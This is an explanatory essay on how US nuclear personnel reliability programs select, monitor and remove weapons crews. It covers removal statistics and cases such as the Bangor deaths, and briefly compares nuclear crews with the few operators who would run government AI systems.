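# Nuclear personnel reliability programs as models for vetting the small crews who run critical systems

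## What is a personnel reliability program, and why do nuclear crews get one?

A personnel reliability program is a set of rules a state uses to choose who may work with its nuclear weapons, monitor them while they do, and remove them when doubts arise. The best documented example is the US Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). It covers service members, civilian employees and contractors who guard, move, maintain or could fire American nuclear weapons, or who handle the codes and communications used to order their firing. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design and build the warheads, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP) for its own staff and contractors. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) notes that the two programs are closely related. Pakistan has its own program, also called the Personnel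 Reliability Program.

Everyone in the American program must already be eligible for a security clearance, which officials grant after looking into a person's past and deciding whether they can trust that person with secrets. Before certifying someone for nuclear duty, a commander must also decide whether that person is fit, today, to handle something that could kill thousands. Someone can be trusted with secrets but unfit for this work for reasons that are nothing to be ashamed of. A discreet and patriotic sergeant who has just lost a child, or has started on a sedating medicine, is no more likely to give away secrets than a week earlier, but few commanders would want that sergeant working on a warhead the same afternoon.

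The governing manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), makes a security clearance one of several inputs. The commander or a delegate, called the certifying official, also weighs health records, the personnel file, a face-to-face interview and evidence of technical skill. The manual's standards include emotional stability, sound judgment, flexibility in an emergency, a positive attitude toward nuclear duty and allegiance to the United States. Anyone who loses a clearance must leave the program, but a commander can also take someone off duty because of a prescription or a bad month at home that has no bearing on secrets. The standards apply both on and off duty, as Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014) reported in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* for the Air Force's public affairs agency.

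Someone who can keep secrets may still be unfit for duty. In a non-nuclear accident on May 26, 1981, a Marine EA-6B jet crashed on the deck of the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, killing 14 people and injuring 44. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams (1986), recounts that investigators found the pilot's blood held six to eleven times the normal level of brompheniramine, an antihistamine that no military physician had prescribed. The Navy concluded that the drug, combined with other stresses, had brought on the pilot's error. An investigator checking whether the pilot could keep secrets would have had no reason to ask about allergy tablets.

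### The dangers, and the people behind them

A 1981 Defense Department directive, which Abrams quotes, listed what the program was meant to prevent: loss, theft, sabotage, unauthorized use, unauthorized destruction, accidental damage and jettison (dropping a weapon from an aircraft, for instance). The current manual gives the effectiveness of the weapons the same weight as their safety and security, because a crew may also fail to carry out a lawful order, a danger outsiders tend to overlook. States keep these weapons largely to deter others, and the weapons deter less if an adversary expects the crews to fail.

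Abrams thought the slow loss of alertness and competence caused by drink, drugs and psychological trouble was far more significant than the possibility of a lone madman at the launch console, which films have made familiar. Rowan (2015) observed in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite a number of close calls. Good vetting, good engineering and good luck could each explain part of that record, but it is impossible to tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

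Security specialists call the person behind such a danger an insider. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank. That definition is too narrow for nuclear work because it requires betrayal, and the *Nimitz* pilot betrayed nobody. A better definition covers anyone whose authorized access could lead to harm, whether or not that person intends it. Such people may be impaired, careless, coerced or disloyal. The Defense Department's manual does not sort insiders into types, but the conduct and conditions it lists for certifying officials to consider fit these four fairly easily.

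Impairment is the type of unreliability that nuclear duty itself helps to produce. Dumas (2001) lists boredom, drinking, drug taking, habit, isolation and long spells of high stress as causes of serious unreliability in systems where a failure can suddenly become critical. Nuclear crews meet most of these at work. In the mid-1980s, by Abrams's account, a missile crew member could spend up to a year of a four-year tour in an underground launch center. Submarine crews lived on an 18-hour cycle, six hours on watch and twelve off, that the human body cannot adjust to, and they suffered insomnia, emotional disturbance and poor coordination. A person can therefore pass every entry test and deteriorate afterwards. Abrams cites Christy and Rasmussen, who reported in 1963 that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved people with no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they first started sensitive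 duties.

Healthy, apparently loyal people can be careless when they are in a hurry or have done the same task too many times. Abrams repeats a story from the Soviet military press about a missile crew trying to improve its launching speed for the sake of socialist competition. The men climbed straight onto the launcher instead of using the required ladders, and damaged the missile. On the American side, he quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who said that communications operators in peacetime often filed messages without reading them.

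Coerced insiders act under pressure from someone else, and a commander can sometimes spot what makes a person vulnerable to that pressure before anyone exploits it. The manual therefore directs attention to unpaid debts, gambling, unexplained wealth, and private conduct that a blackmailer could threaten to expose. Paying off the debt or telling the commander the secret removes much of the leverage, and the manual allows certifying officials to take such steps into account.

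The disloyal insider is the hardest of the four for a reliability program to find, because a disloyal person can also be steady. John Walker was a Navy petty officer, a communications specialist on a Polaris missile submarine, and a certified member of the PRP. From 1968 he led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union. Abrams counts the case as a failure of the program, which neither predicted nor detected his spying. It was at least as much a failure of the clearance system, since Walker sold secrets. The two kinds of vetting overlap here, and Walker, who was calm and competent but dishonest, passed both.

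### Locks, partners and people

Concern about both the people who handled nuclear weapons and the hardware grew in the same few years. In 1957 and 1958 the US Air Force engaged a group of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists to consider human fallibility and nuclear safeguards. According to Abrams, they concluded that effective screening might make an unauthorized launch less likely but could never make every act involving a nuclear weapon safe. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), an October 1958 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, proposed putting locks on the weapons and making more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing without authorization. The Defense Department set up the PRP in the early 1960s, according to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (GAO, 1992), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.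 Vetting has been used alongside physical and technical controls ever since.

These controls include fences, alarms, armed guards and permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. They also include the two-person rule, under which no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or in a position to complete a critical act alone. Each partner must know the task well enough to spot a wrong move by the other, so misuse requires either collusion or two failures at once.

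In the 1980s, four officers in two separate underground centers each had to decide to fire a squadron's land-based missiles, and any other center could send a command to inhibit the launch. Abrams therefore judged an unauthorized launch of these missiles unlikely. He worried more about shorter-range weapons, which had looser controls and whose codes commanders might hand out early in a crisis.

Vetting can reduce risks that coded locks and partners do not remove. Dumas argues that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. Two people on the same night shift are tired at the same hour, and they may also be friends. Coded locks still require somebody to keep and issue the codes, so the manual places code custodians in the program along with the people who handle the weapons. When Abrams wrote in 1986, the Navy had no such locks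 on its submarine-launched missiles, and the main barrier to an unauthorized launch at sea was the number of sane and sober people who would have had to take part.

### The stages of vetting

Vetting begins before anyone looks at a candidate, when officials decide how many posts there should be. The manual requires units to keep nuclear positions to the minimum the mission needs, and certifying officials review the list every year to add or cancel posts. A clerk or cook in a missile unit who has no access to the weapons needs no certification. A crane operator who lifts weapons without knowing how they work holds a "controlled" post. A technician with both access and technical knowledge holds a "critical" one, which requires a higher clearance. Cutting a post is the only measure in the system that requires no judgment of character, because a person without access cannot misuse it.

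The next step is screening, in which officials investigate the candidate's background, medical staff review the health records, and the certifying official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate before deciding. Up to this point the procedure resembles careful hiring for any sensitive job.

A reliability program is distinctive because it keeps evaluating people after certifying them. In this continuing evaluation, supervisors observe certified people at work, medical staff report anything that could affect performance, laboratories test for drugs, and the people themselves must report doubts about their own condition and one another's. Martin and Mercer make the same distinction for organizations in general, between "pre-trust" measures such as screening and "in-trust" measures such as monitoring after access begins. They also warn that many personnel security practices have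 little solid evidence behind them. The case for continuing evaluation rests less on measured results than on the reasoning that, if the job wears people down, a judgment made on the first day becomes outdated.

The last stage is removal, which may be temporary (suspension) or formal and recorded (decertification). GAO stressed in 1992 that removal is not a punishment and is independent of any disciplinary measure. The program encourages people to take themselves off duty temporarily when grief, stress or illness might impair their judgment. It depends heavily on what people are willing to tell their commanders, and a crew member who expects to be punished for admitting a problem has a good reason to hide it.

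### How many people

The program had 119,625 people at the end of 1975 and 66,510 by 1990, about 1,800 of them civilians. Two thirds of the drop came after 1985. In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1991) attributed the decline mainly to a smaller stockpile, fewer storage sites and automated surveillance that reduced the need for guards. None of these causes involves how strictly commanders judged people.

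The latest published count appears to be the one in GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). On December 31, 2016, the PRP covered 10,603 people: 5,919 in the Air Force, 3,880 in the Navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the Army. By then the Air Force had moved its guards into a separate program, built on its standards for who may carry a firearm, which covered another 36,464. The combined total of 47,067 is the fairer comparison with 1990 and implies a fall of less than a third, whereas the PRP count alone implies a fall of five sixths. The combined total may be too high, since the firearms standards apply to Air Force personnel more widely and the count could include guards who work nowhere near a nuclear weapon. Commanders therefore trusted tens of thousands of Americans with nuclear duties in 2016, about ten thousand of them in posts outside the Air Force's guard force.

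Governments may face a similar choice about who runs their AI systems, and it would involve far fewer people. Governments have always needed many clerks, inspectors, police officers and soldiers, each of whom could delay, question or refuse an order. If AI comes to do most of their work, powers once spread over thousands of officials could pass to a few state AI operators, meaning the people able to change, redirect, copy or switch off the systems that carry out the functions of government. Like a missile officer, any of these operators could be impaired, careless, coerced or disloyal, but fewer colleagues would be in a position to notice.

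## How does the United States choose, watch and remove its nuclear personnel?

The Defense Department's 2015 manual still governs the program. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to July 10, 2026, shows the manual at Change 4 of May 2022, which only updated references and office names. (The Defense Department now uses the name Department of War.) The manual's parent instruction, a short policy document, has been at Change 3 since October 2019, according to the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*. More has changed in the Air Force, which runs the land-based missiles and the bombers. Its April 2024 supplement, the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), reprints the department's text and adds rules, some of them stricter.

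The example of a fictional officer, Lieutenant Hanley, shows how the rules fit together. She has just received her commission through a university officer-training program. The Air Force plans to send her to a missile squadron, where she and one partner will staff an underground launch center.

### Grading the post

The Air Force graded Hanley's job before it chose her. The Department of Defense's manual bases its two grades, critical and controlled, on access and technical knowledge. "Access" means an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, one of its critical components or the code material that controls its use. "Technical knowledge" means knowing how to deliberately do something that could arm, release, disable or detonate a weapon without authority, and that routine monitoring could miss. A post is critical if it combines access with technical knowledge, or if its holder could directly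 or indirectly cause a launch, as a missile crew member could.

The manual's table of typical posts applies these definitions to dozens of jobs, including these:

| Post | Grade |
|---|---|
| Missile crew member, or pilot of an aircraft that delivers nuclear weapons | Critical |
| Pilot of a transport aircraft that carries weapons as cargo | Controlled |
| Person who distributes the sealed authenticators used to check that an order is genuine | Critical |
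| Person who prepares targeting material | Critical |
| Bomb-disposal technician assigned to a nuclear accident task force | Critical |
| Bomb-disposal technician who gives only initial emergency support | None |
| Air Force backup guard posted inside a restricted area | Controlled |
| Air Force backup guard posted outside one | None |

The grade depends more on what a person could do without a colleague noticing than on how close they get to a weapon. Someone who prepares targeting material in an office gets the higher grade, even though they may never see a warhead, while a pilot who transports warheads gets the lower one.

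Fewer people have to join the program because the definition of access excludes anyone watched by certified staff who could detect an improper action. A plumber can therefore repair a pipe beside a weapon without joining, provided that the escort is paying attention and would recognize tampering.

Hanley's certifying official is vetted too. That official must hold a post graded at the unit's highest level, and the reviewing official must first screen and certify them. The reviewing official needs certification only if other nuclear duties require it. In the Air Force, one person cannot fill both roles for the same unit.

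### The decision to certify

Vetting starts before Hanley leaves for missile training. In a step called administrative qualification, the Air Force checks that people meet the program's standards before they move or begin a course. A central cell at the Air Force Personnel Center screens most active-duty members and can turn down junior ranks without consulting their next base. The cell does not handle newly commissioned officers, so the commander at Hanley's training program screens her by the same standards as a missile base. Under the Department of the Air Force's supplement, the commander's unit must then keep monitoring her until she arrives at her new base and warn the commander there of anything that could affect her eligibility.

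At the missile base, Hanley's new commander becomes her certifying official and makes the formal decision. The four qualifying criteria in the Department of Defense's manual require her to be stable, dependable, flexible, mentally alert, technically proficient and socially well adjusted, and to have sound judgment, personal integrity, allegiance and a positive attitude.

A critical post requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, based on an investigation completed within the past five years. (A controlled post requires Secret.) The commander also reviews Hanley's personnel file in detail, any other official records, and whatever is known locally about her conduct. Because she has never done nuclear work, reviewers at the base must read her personnel and health records in full.

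A "competent medical authority," a clinician trained and appointed by the military, screens Hanley's health records or supervises specially trained staff who do. This clinician is sometimes a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinician alone decides which medical facts bear on the program and passes those to the commander, who alone decides what they mean for her fitness. This keeps most of her medical history from the commander while leaving one identifiable person accountable for the outcome. If the records are too thin to judge, the clinician examines her, with a mental health consultation "when indicated." An applicant with a full file and no sign of trouble might therefore never meet a psychologist.

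The commander must also interview Hanley in person, and cannot combine the interview with the routine briefing for new arrivals. The commander explains the standards, the importance of her work, and her duty to report problems in herself and her colleagues. Hanley must show the potential to develop the technical skill the job requires. The Air Force requires a drug test within 30 duty days before or after a first certification, so a new crew member could begin work before giving a sample.

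The commander weighs these findings using nine "suitability factors": personal conduct; emotional, mental and personality disorders; finances; crime; drugs; alcohol; sexual harassment and assault; security violations; and misuse of computer systems. For each factor, the manual lists facts that should cause concern and facts that might excuse them. For example, a history of unpaid bills counts against Hanley, but less so if a medical emergency or a divorce caused it and she has started paying. The commander then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, without a score or pass mark.

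Allegiance is not one of the nine suitability factors, and none of them concerns political opinions. A commander who doubted Hanley's allegiance would have to point to something she had done, such as disclosing secrets, or rely on the investigation behind her clearance. The American program requires loyalty, but its detailed guidance is almost entirely about steadiness, honesty and self-control.

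The requirement of a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty" is harder to interpret. The manual does not define it, and lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" as a concern under emotional and mental disorders. Read narrowly, the requirement means that Hanley must be willing to do the job, including carrying out a lawful order to launch. A broader reading would exclude people for complaining about the work or having moral doubts about it. The narrow reading fits the program's role in deterrence better, and the program depends on candor, which would suffer under the broad reading because crews would learn to keep their doubts to themselves.

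A few findings take the decision out of the commander's hands. The manual requires exclusion for:

- drug dealing;
- any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks;
- severe substance use disorder;
- failure to complete prescribed alcohol treatment;
- the loss of a security clearance;
- the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability.

Marijuana use before joining the service is not on the list, and the commander decides with medical advice how much it matters. Loss of confidence is an odd entry because the commander both decides on removal and supplies the reason for it. If Hanley's commander stops trusting her, that alone meets a condition for mandatory removal. The main restraint is that someone more senior must approve the decision.

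### Working before the investigation is finished

A squadron may need crew members before their background investigations are finished. Suppose Hanley has Secret eligibility from a recent investigation, but the deeper one for Top Secret is still open. Her commander may grant an interim certification if she passes every other part of the screening. In the Air Force, the commander and the base's information security office must also review her security questionnaire and judge the risk acceptable. Supervisors and the guards who control entry learn of her interim status, and her access badge and the entry lists carry a special mark.

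The manual forbids a two-person team in which both members have only interim certification. It gives no reason, but this fits the two-person rule, which relies on partners to check each other. The ban ensures that at least one of them has been through the whole process, including a completed investigation.

To illustrate the ban's benefit with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of people with open investigations have a serious hidden problem, against 0.5% of people whose investigations are complete. If one partner's problem is independent of the other's, both members of an interim pair would have a problem in 1 of every 2,500 cases (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). For a mixed pair, the figure would be 1 in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001). The problems would not be independent if a hostile state planted two recruits together, but the ban helps most in that case, because two recent arrivals are likely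 to hold interim status at the same time.

The Defense Department's manual allows interim certification for both critical and controlled posts. The Department of the Air Force has abolished it for controlled posts, though they are the less sensitive ones, and kept it for critical posts. This may be because controlled posts need only a Secret clearance, which many service members already have, whereas a new missile officer often has to move up to Top Secret.

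### Watching people after they are certified

Once Hanley starts work, her commander must observe her behavior and performance "on a frequent and consistent basis." The Department of Defense's manual defines the certifying official as someone with enough personal contact with every certified subordinate to keep judging them. No commander can watch an officer who spends her shifts underground, so the manual allows the official to base the judgment on many people's combined observations.

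Certified people must report to the commander on themselves and one another. Supervisors and senior enlisted leaders must also pass on what they see, and the Air Force's criminal investigators must share relevant findings. If Hanley fails to report, the Department of the Air Force's supplement allows her commander to treat her silence as evidence against her own reliability. The rule puts crew partners in an awkward position, because the person who shares Hanley's shifts is best placed to notice that she is struggling, but must keep working with her after reporting her.

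Medical reporting is stricter and faster. Hanley must tell clinic staff that she is in the program before they treat her. If she sees a doctor off base or by video, she must tell her unit about any treatment that might affect her reliability. When a clinician prescribes a sedating, narcotic or psychoactive drug that could cloud her ability to make critical decisions, the commander must be told immediately. In general, medical notifications must arrive before the person next performs nuclear duty. The Air Force also tests every certified service member for drugs each calendar year.

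Gaps in observation call for extra checks. If Hanley is away on leave or deployment for more than 60 days and her unit cannot keep evaluating her, reviewers must screen her records for that period and her commander must interview her before she returns to duty. Reservists face a similar check after 75 days without nuclear duty or training. For people whose normal work keeps them out of sight, commanders can use credit checks, additional drug tests and calls to civilian employers. A general or an equivalent civilian official must approve each of these arrangements, and the Pentagon reviews them every year.

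People in designated command-and-control posts are also subject to random polygraph examinations. They include those who prepare authentication codes and those who have both the codes and the communications needed to send a launch order. The examinations look for disloyalty through questions about spying and other counterintelligence matters, so a commander would learn little from them about exhaustion or drinking.

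The manual also calls for a new background investigation every five years. Under that schedule, an unreported arrest at a random time would go unnoticed for two and a half years on average. The Air Force has now enrolled its people in continuous vetting, a government program of automated checks on criminal, financial and other records. Hanley still fills in a new security questionnaire every five years, but officials no longer have to wait for it. When the system flags something, the base's security office can alert her commander, who considers whether to suspend her. If the clearance authorities have already examined the matter, the commander does not order a second investigation.

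Automated checks therefore shorten the delay in detecting problems that leave a record, such as arrests and unpaid debts. Insomnia, grief or growing contempt for the job leaves no record until it leads to something worse. The program still depends on Hanley, her colleagues and her doctors being willing to report these problems.

### Suspension, decertification and return

In her second year at the base, Hanley becomes depressed, and a doctor prescribes medication that could slow her thinking. The doctor tells her commander enough to decide whether to suspend her, and the commander does. The commander can do this without anyone's approval and without proving misconduct. The Department of Defense's manual allows an initial suspension of up to three months, which the commander can extend three months at a time to a maximum of one year. The commander must at least suspend anyone in the program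 who is suspected of suicidal behavior, has an alcohol-related incident or is diagnosed with alcohol use disorder.

Most of the excusing conditions in the manual allow a person to return to duty. The commander can give weight to a mental health professional's recent opinion that a disorder is under control and unlikely to return, or to evidence that the instability was temporary and caused by a death or a marital breakup. The Air Force lets a commander end a suspension as soon as the reason for it has gone or no longer affects reliability. If the problem persists, the commander must complete a decertification before the year allowed for suspension runs out.

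Decertification requires a second person's agreement. Within 15 working days of deciding that Hanley no longer meets the standards, her commander must give her the reasons in writing and tell her that the reviewing official will examine the case. The reviewing official can seek more information from the commander, the medical staff and Hanley herself, and then has 15 working days to notify her of the result. If the official approves the decertification, she leaves her post and the decision goes on her permanent record. Otherwise, the Air Force destroys the case file and the form.

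Each service must report its decertifications to the Pentagon every year, sorted by cause. The Department of the Air Force's coding rules make those figures harder to interpret. When a case has several causes, drugs take precedence over alcohol, alcohol over medical and mental conditions, and all of these over crime and personal conduct. A depressed officer who starts drinking would therefore count as an alcohol case. One code also covers sexual harassment, money troubles and physical illness, although more detailed codes beneath it separate some of these.

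A decertified officer can return only if the reason for removal no longer exists and the head of the service, or an office acting on the head's behalf, approves. In the Air Force, Hanley can ask for reconsideration herself, but the request must go up the chain of command with recommendations from the officials who removed her, and a headquarters office decides. If she succeeds, she goes through the initial screening again. A person removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive outpatient or higher-level treatment, comply strictly with a year of aftercare and receive a favorable prognosis.

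### Why people may still hide illness

The Department of the Air Force's supplement to the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) says that removal is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action" and that failing to qualify need not count against someone for other work. It cites the instruction for both points. The supplement also warns commanders not to use the program to manage assignments or to avoid risk by removing people.

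Besides encouraging candor, the policy lets a commander act on a doubt that would never justify a punishment. Commanders need to be able to do this because waiting for proof means leaving a possibly unfit officer at the console.

Hanley may nevertheless see little difference between removal and punishment. The Air Force trained her to launch missiles, and she cannot do that job while suspended. Her supervisor learns the "nature and circumstances" of the suspension. The base's security office also learns of it, because it must decide whether to report the case to the insider-threat program. An officer who sought help for depression could reasonably find that alarming. If the suspension leads to decertification, the record is permanent. Her colleagues may have to cover her shifts, and she may suspect they resent it.

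An officer who reports her depression will almost certainly be suspended. If she hides it, she faces worse consequences, but only if someone finds out. Suppose being caught would damage her career five times as much as reporting. If she considered only her career, she would hide the illness whenever she thought the chance of discovery was below one in five. Early depression is easy to conceal, so her estimate could well be that low. Many officers would report anyway, out of duty or concern for their partners.

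Commanders can respond by making hidden problems more likely to be discovered or less damaging to admit. More searching of medical records does the first, but it also gives Hanley a reason to avoid doctors, since never seeing one is the surest way to keep a diagnosis out of her records. She would then be ill and untreated, and the commander would know less than before. Making problems less damaging to admit avoids this, and several rules attempt it. A clinician who treats someone for personal trauma must report a relevant diagnosis but may not disclose the event behind it. If a victim of sexual assault chooses a confidential form of reporting, the clinician can recommend a suspension without telling the commander why. Promptly correcting a false statement also counts in a person's favor, if they do so before anyone confronts them.

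It is hard to know how often certified people hide illness, because successfully hidden cases are never counted. Self-reports are also ambiguous, since a rise could mean that crews are less healthy or that they are more willing to report illness.

Excessive procedure can also discourage candor, because each extra form is another chance for an ordinary complaint to turn into a case. *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, an article from Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an earlier rewrite of the Air Force's rules that aimed to clarify the standards and remove additions made by individual bases. The program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012. The department's manual now forbids the services and their units to add their own requirements but lets them write procedures, and the 2024 supplement shows how much they can still add as procedure.

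### The Energy Department's program

The civilian side divides these judgments among more people. In July 2002 the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging two schemes, the Personnel Security Assurance Program and the Personnel Assurance Program, into what became the HRP. The HRP's rules form Part 712 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, from the government's continuously updated online edition of those regulations, recorded changes to Part 712 in the two weeks before July 10, 2026, so some details of the earlier rules may no longer apply.

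Suppose Hanley recovers, leaves the Air Force and takes a job at a plant that dismantles warheads. According to the eCFR's *General requirements for HRP certification*, she needs a "Q" access authorization, the Energy Department's counterpart to a Top Secret clearance. She must also sign releases and waivers and complete training. Before she is certified, and every year afterward, she goes through four reviews: one by her supervisor, a medical assessment, an evaluation by management and a check by the department's personnel security staff.

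For someone with Hanley's history, the yearly medical assessment is the most important difference from the military program. In the Air Force, the commander depended heavily on existing records and on what she chose to disclose, and a psychologist became involved only if something called for it. At the plant, everyone is assessed every year, and a designated psychologist works with a designated physician. This singles nobody out, and she can no longer go unnoticed by avoiding doctors, although she could still answer dishonestly.

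Between assessments, employees must immediately tell the medical staff about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, according to the rules published by FindLaw. The medical staff then consider whether to recommend temporary removal. The Air Force requires its personnel to report only conditions and treatment that may affect reliability, which leaves more of the judgment to the person who is ill.

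The two departments' drug and alcohol rules also differ. The Energy Department requires random tests for both at least once every 12 months, according to the provisions reproduced by FindLaw, while the Defense Department's manual requires drug tests but has no matching rule for alcohol. Someone who took a hallucinogen more than five years ago and has never had a flashback from it can still qualify for the Energy Department's HRP, but the military manual excludes for life anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The danger of the work doesn't obviously explain this difference, which suggests that at least one department based its rule more on custom or caution than on evidence. For designated posts, the HRP also requires a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph.

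Removal at the plant begins with the supervisor, who can take Hanley off her duties at once and give written notice. An HRP management official then directs a temporary removal while others evaluate her. If the concern is about security, the case goes to the HRP certifying official and the department's personnel security office, under the rules that govern clearances. Under the regulation, removal alone is not a reason to cut a person's pay or benefits or to change their employment status. This protection is more concrete than a statement that removal is not a punishment, and the military manual has no similar provision. After treatment for drugs or alcohol, the certifying official may reinstate someone, who then faces three years of unannounced follow-up tests.

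The HRP also lets people challenge a decision outside their own line of management. They can ask for reconsideration or for a certification review hearing before an administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. An under secretary makes the final decision. An Air Force officer's request, by contrast, goes through the same chain of command that removed her.

A hearing takes time and exposes private medical facts to more people. But safety depends on how quickly a supervisor can remove someone, and a hearing does not slow that down because the person is already off duty when it begins. This weakens the objection a squadron commander might raise, that nobody should have to argue before a judge about who is fit to sit at a launch console. A hearing can also protect the program from a supervisor who uses a claim of unreliability to get rid of an awkward employee.

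## How much unreliability does the vetting catch?

To judge how well the PRP works, we would need to know how many unfit people it removes and how many it misses. Pentagon officials count the removals every year, but nobody has a count of the people they miss. The evidence about those people comes from surveys, scandals and the records of the civilian nuclear industry.

The longest published series of removals appears to be the one that Abrams assembled for 1975 to 1990. It includes these years:

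| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30% of decertifications, more than any other cause, followed by mental, physical or character traits at 20% and alcohol at 11%. No data series that runs past 1990 seems to be public. In 1992 GAO reported only that fewer than 4% of certified personnel had permanently lost their certification each year over the past several years. Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, still relied on data that ended in 1990.

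### Why removals fell

The share of people removed each year fell by about a third between 1975 and 1990. Commanders might have become laxer, or better screening might have kept more unsuitable people out. Abrams thought the most important factor was the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys support him. Among service members aged 18 to 25, nearly 40% said in 1980 that they had used drugs in the past month, compared with about 14% in 1985.

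The removal rate was still 4.9% in 1983, two years after the policy began, but fell to 2.6% by 1986. The delay makes sense because a new test first exposes existing users and only later deters people from using or keeps users from joining.

Abrams's two papers suggest that the drop in drug removals explains only a little over half of the decline in the overall removal rate. In 1986 Abrams attributed 33% of the 51,199 removals from 1975 to 1984 to drug abuse, which is about 16,900 people. The 1991 paper reports 19,863 drug removals through 1990, which leaves about 3,000 for 1985 to 1990. Drug removals therefore fell from about 1.5% of people in the program a year to 0.6%, while removals for all other reasons fell from about 3.0% to 2.3%.

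Either better screening or laxer enforcement could explain much of the rest. Abrams found no evidence of laxity, and one rule change made removal easier, because commanders no longer needed a medical authority to confirm that someone's behavior was aberrant. But laxity is hard to detect from outside, since a commander who overlooks a problem has little reason to write it down.

Commanders had motives to overlook problems. In 1969 an Air Force major testified that he had kept three men on nuclear security work, despite knowing of their psychiatric problems, because he was short of staff. In 1982 congressional investigators described an Army missile battalion with four marijuana dealers. The married couple who ran the business, both in the Army, said that 125 others in the unit were users. Twenty-three of the people involved were in the PRP, and they stayed in it because officials lacked the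 hard evidence needed to deny them clearances. Neither case would have appeared in the removal figures at the time.

### How many unfit people stayed in post

Abrams inferred from the 1990 figures that the nuclear forces contained on average "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" at any one time. This does not follow, because 1,900 people were removed over a year, and the number present on a given day also depends on how long each served before being caught.

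If the 1,900 people had been unfit for an average of one month before removal, about 160 of them would have been in post on a typical day (1,900 ÷ 12). With an average of six months the number would be 950, and with two years it would be 3,800. These figures exclude unfit people who were never caught. The true number in post on a typical day could therefore have been well below or well above 1,900. Some of those removed were not unstable in the ordinary sense, since the causes included negligence and a poor attitude to the work.

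The removal figures are better evidence about screening at entry. Abrams calculated that if people stayed in the program for four years, the removals from 1975 to 1984 amounted to 18% of those who had passed the screening. Some of the people removed had probably deteriorated on the job, but initial certification was still a weak guide to someone's reliability over the next four years.

Anonymous surveys give a rough idea of how many people the program missed. In 1988, 9% of American military personnel said they had used drugs in the past year. The PRP was removing about 0.6% of its members a year for drug abuse at the time. If drug use had been as common inside the program as outside it, commanders would have removed about one user in fifteen. Use was probably less common inside, because commanders had screened these people and could remove them for it. Even if only 3% of certified people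 used drugs, commanders would have removed only about one user in five. Some of the users who stayed may have tried marijuana once, which did not always lead to removal.

A proper evaluation could have replaced guesswork about how much unreliability the vetting catches, but Abrams wrote in 1986 that no independent evaluations were available and that it was unclear whether the military had ever carried one out.

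### What colleagues knew at Bangor

The submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, had 1,024 certified people and about 1,700 nuclear weapons when a series of violent deaths drew attention to its vetting. Abrams describes four cases within about a year, all involving people who had been through the PRP.

In January 1989, Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself while on duty in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked of killing himself, injured his arms and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who had died in Vietnam. In July, Tommy Metcalf, a technician on the crew responsible for firing the submarine *Alaska*'s missiles, murdered an elderly couple in their home. In August, police arrested William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had served for five years on a nuclear submarine, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.

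The last case came in January 1990. According to the official account, Shyam Drizpaul, who did the same job as Metcalf on the submarine *Michigan*, shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk and then killed himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and claimed that Drizpaul had been murdered. Navy investigators learned that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

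Better reporting might have led commanders to remove Jelly and Drizpaul, since people around them had seen plenty to report. It would not obviously have helped with Metcalf. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no problem with how it had screened him. None of the four cases involved misuse of a nuclear weapon, and four cases at one base cannot show how common such people were. They do show that a certified person could be in serious trouble for weeks without any supervisor hearing of it.

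GAO found that such silence among colleagues was normal. The Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters told its reviewers that supervisors seldom learned of a possible problem from a person's colleagues. The directive then in force did not require anyone to report a peer. Jelly's fellow Marines said they had not reported his talk of suicide because he was always "joking around." The Navy was concerned that its people were reluctant to report one another. The Pentagon responded by drafting the duty to report that certified people have today, but the later exam cheating among missile officers at Malmstrom showed that a formal duty does not ensure that friends will report each other.

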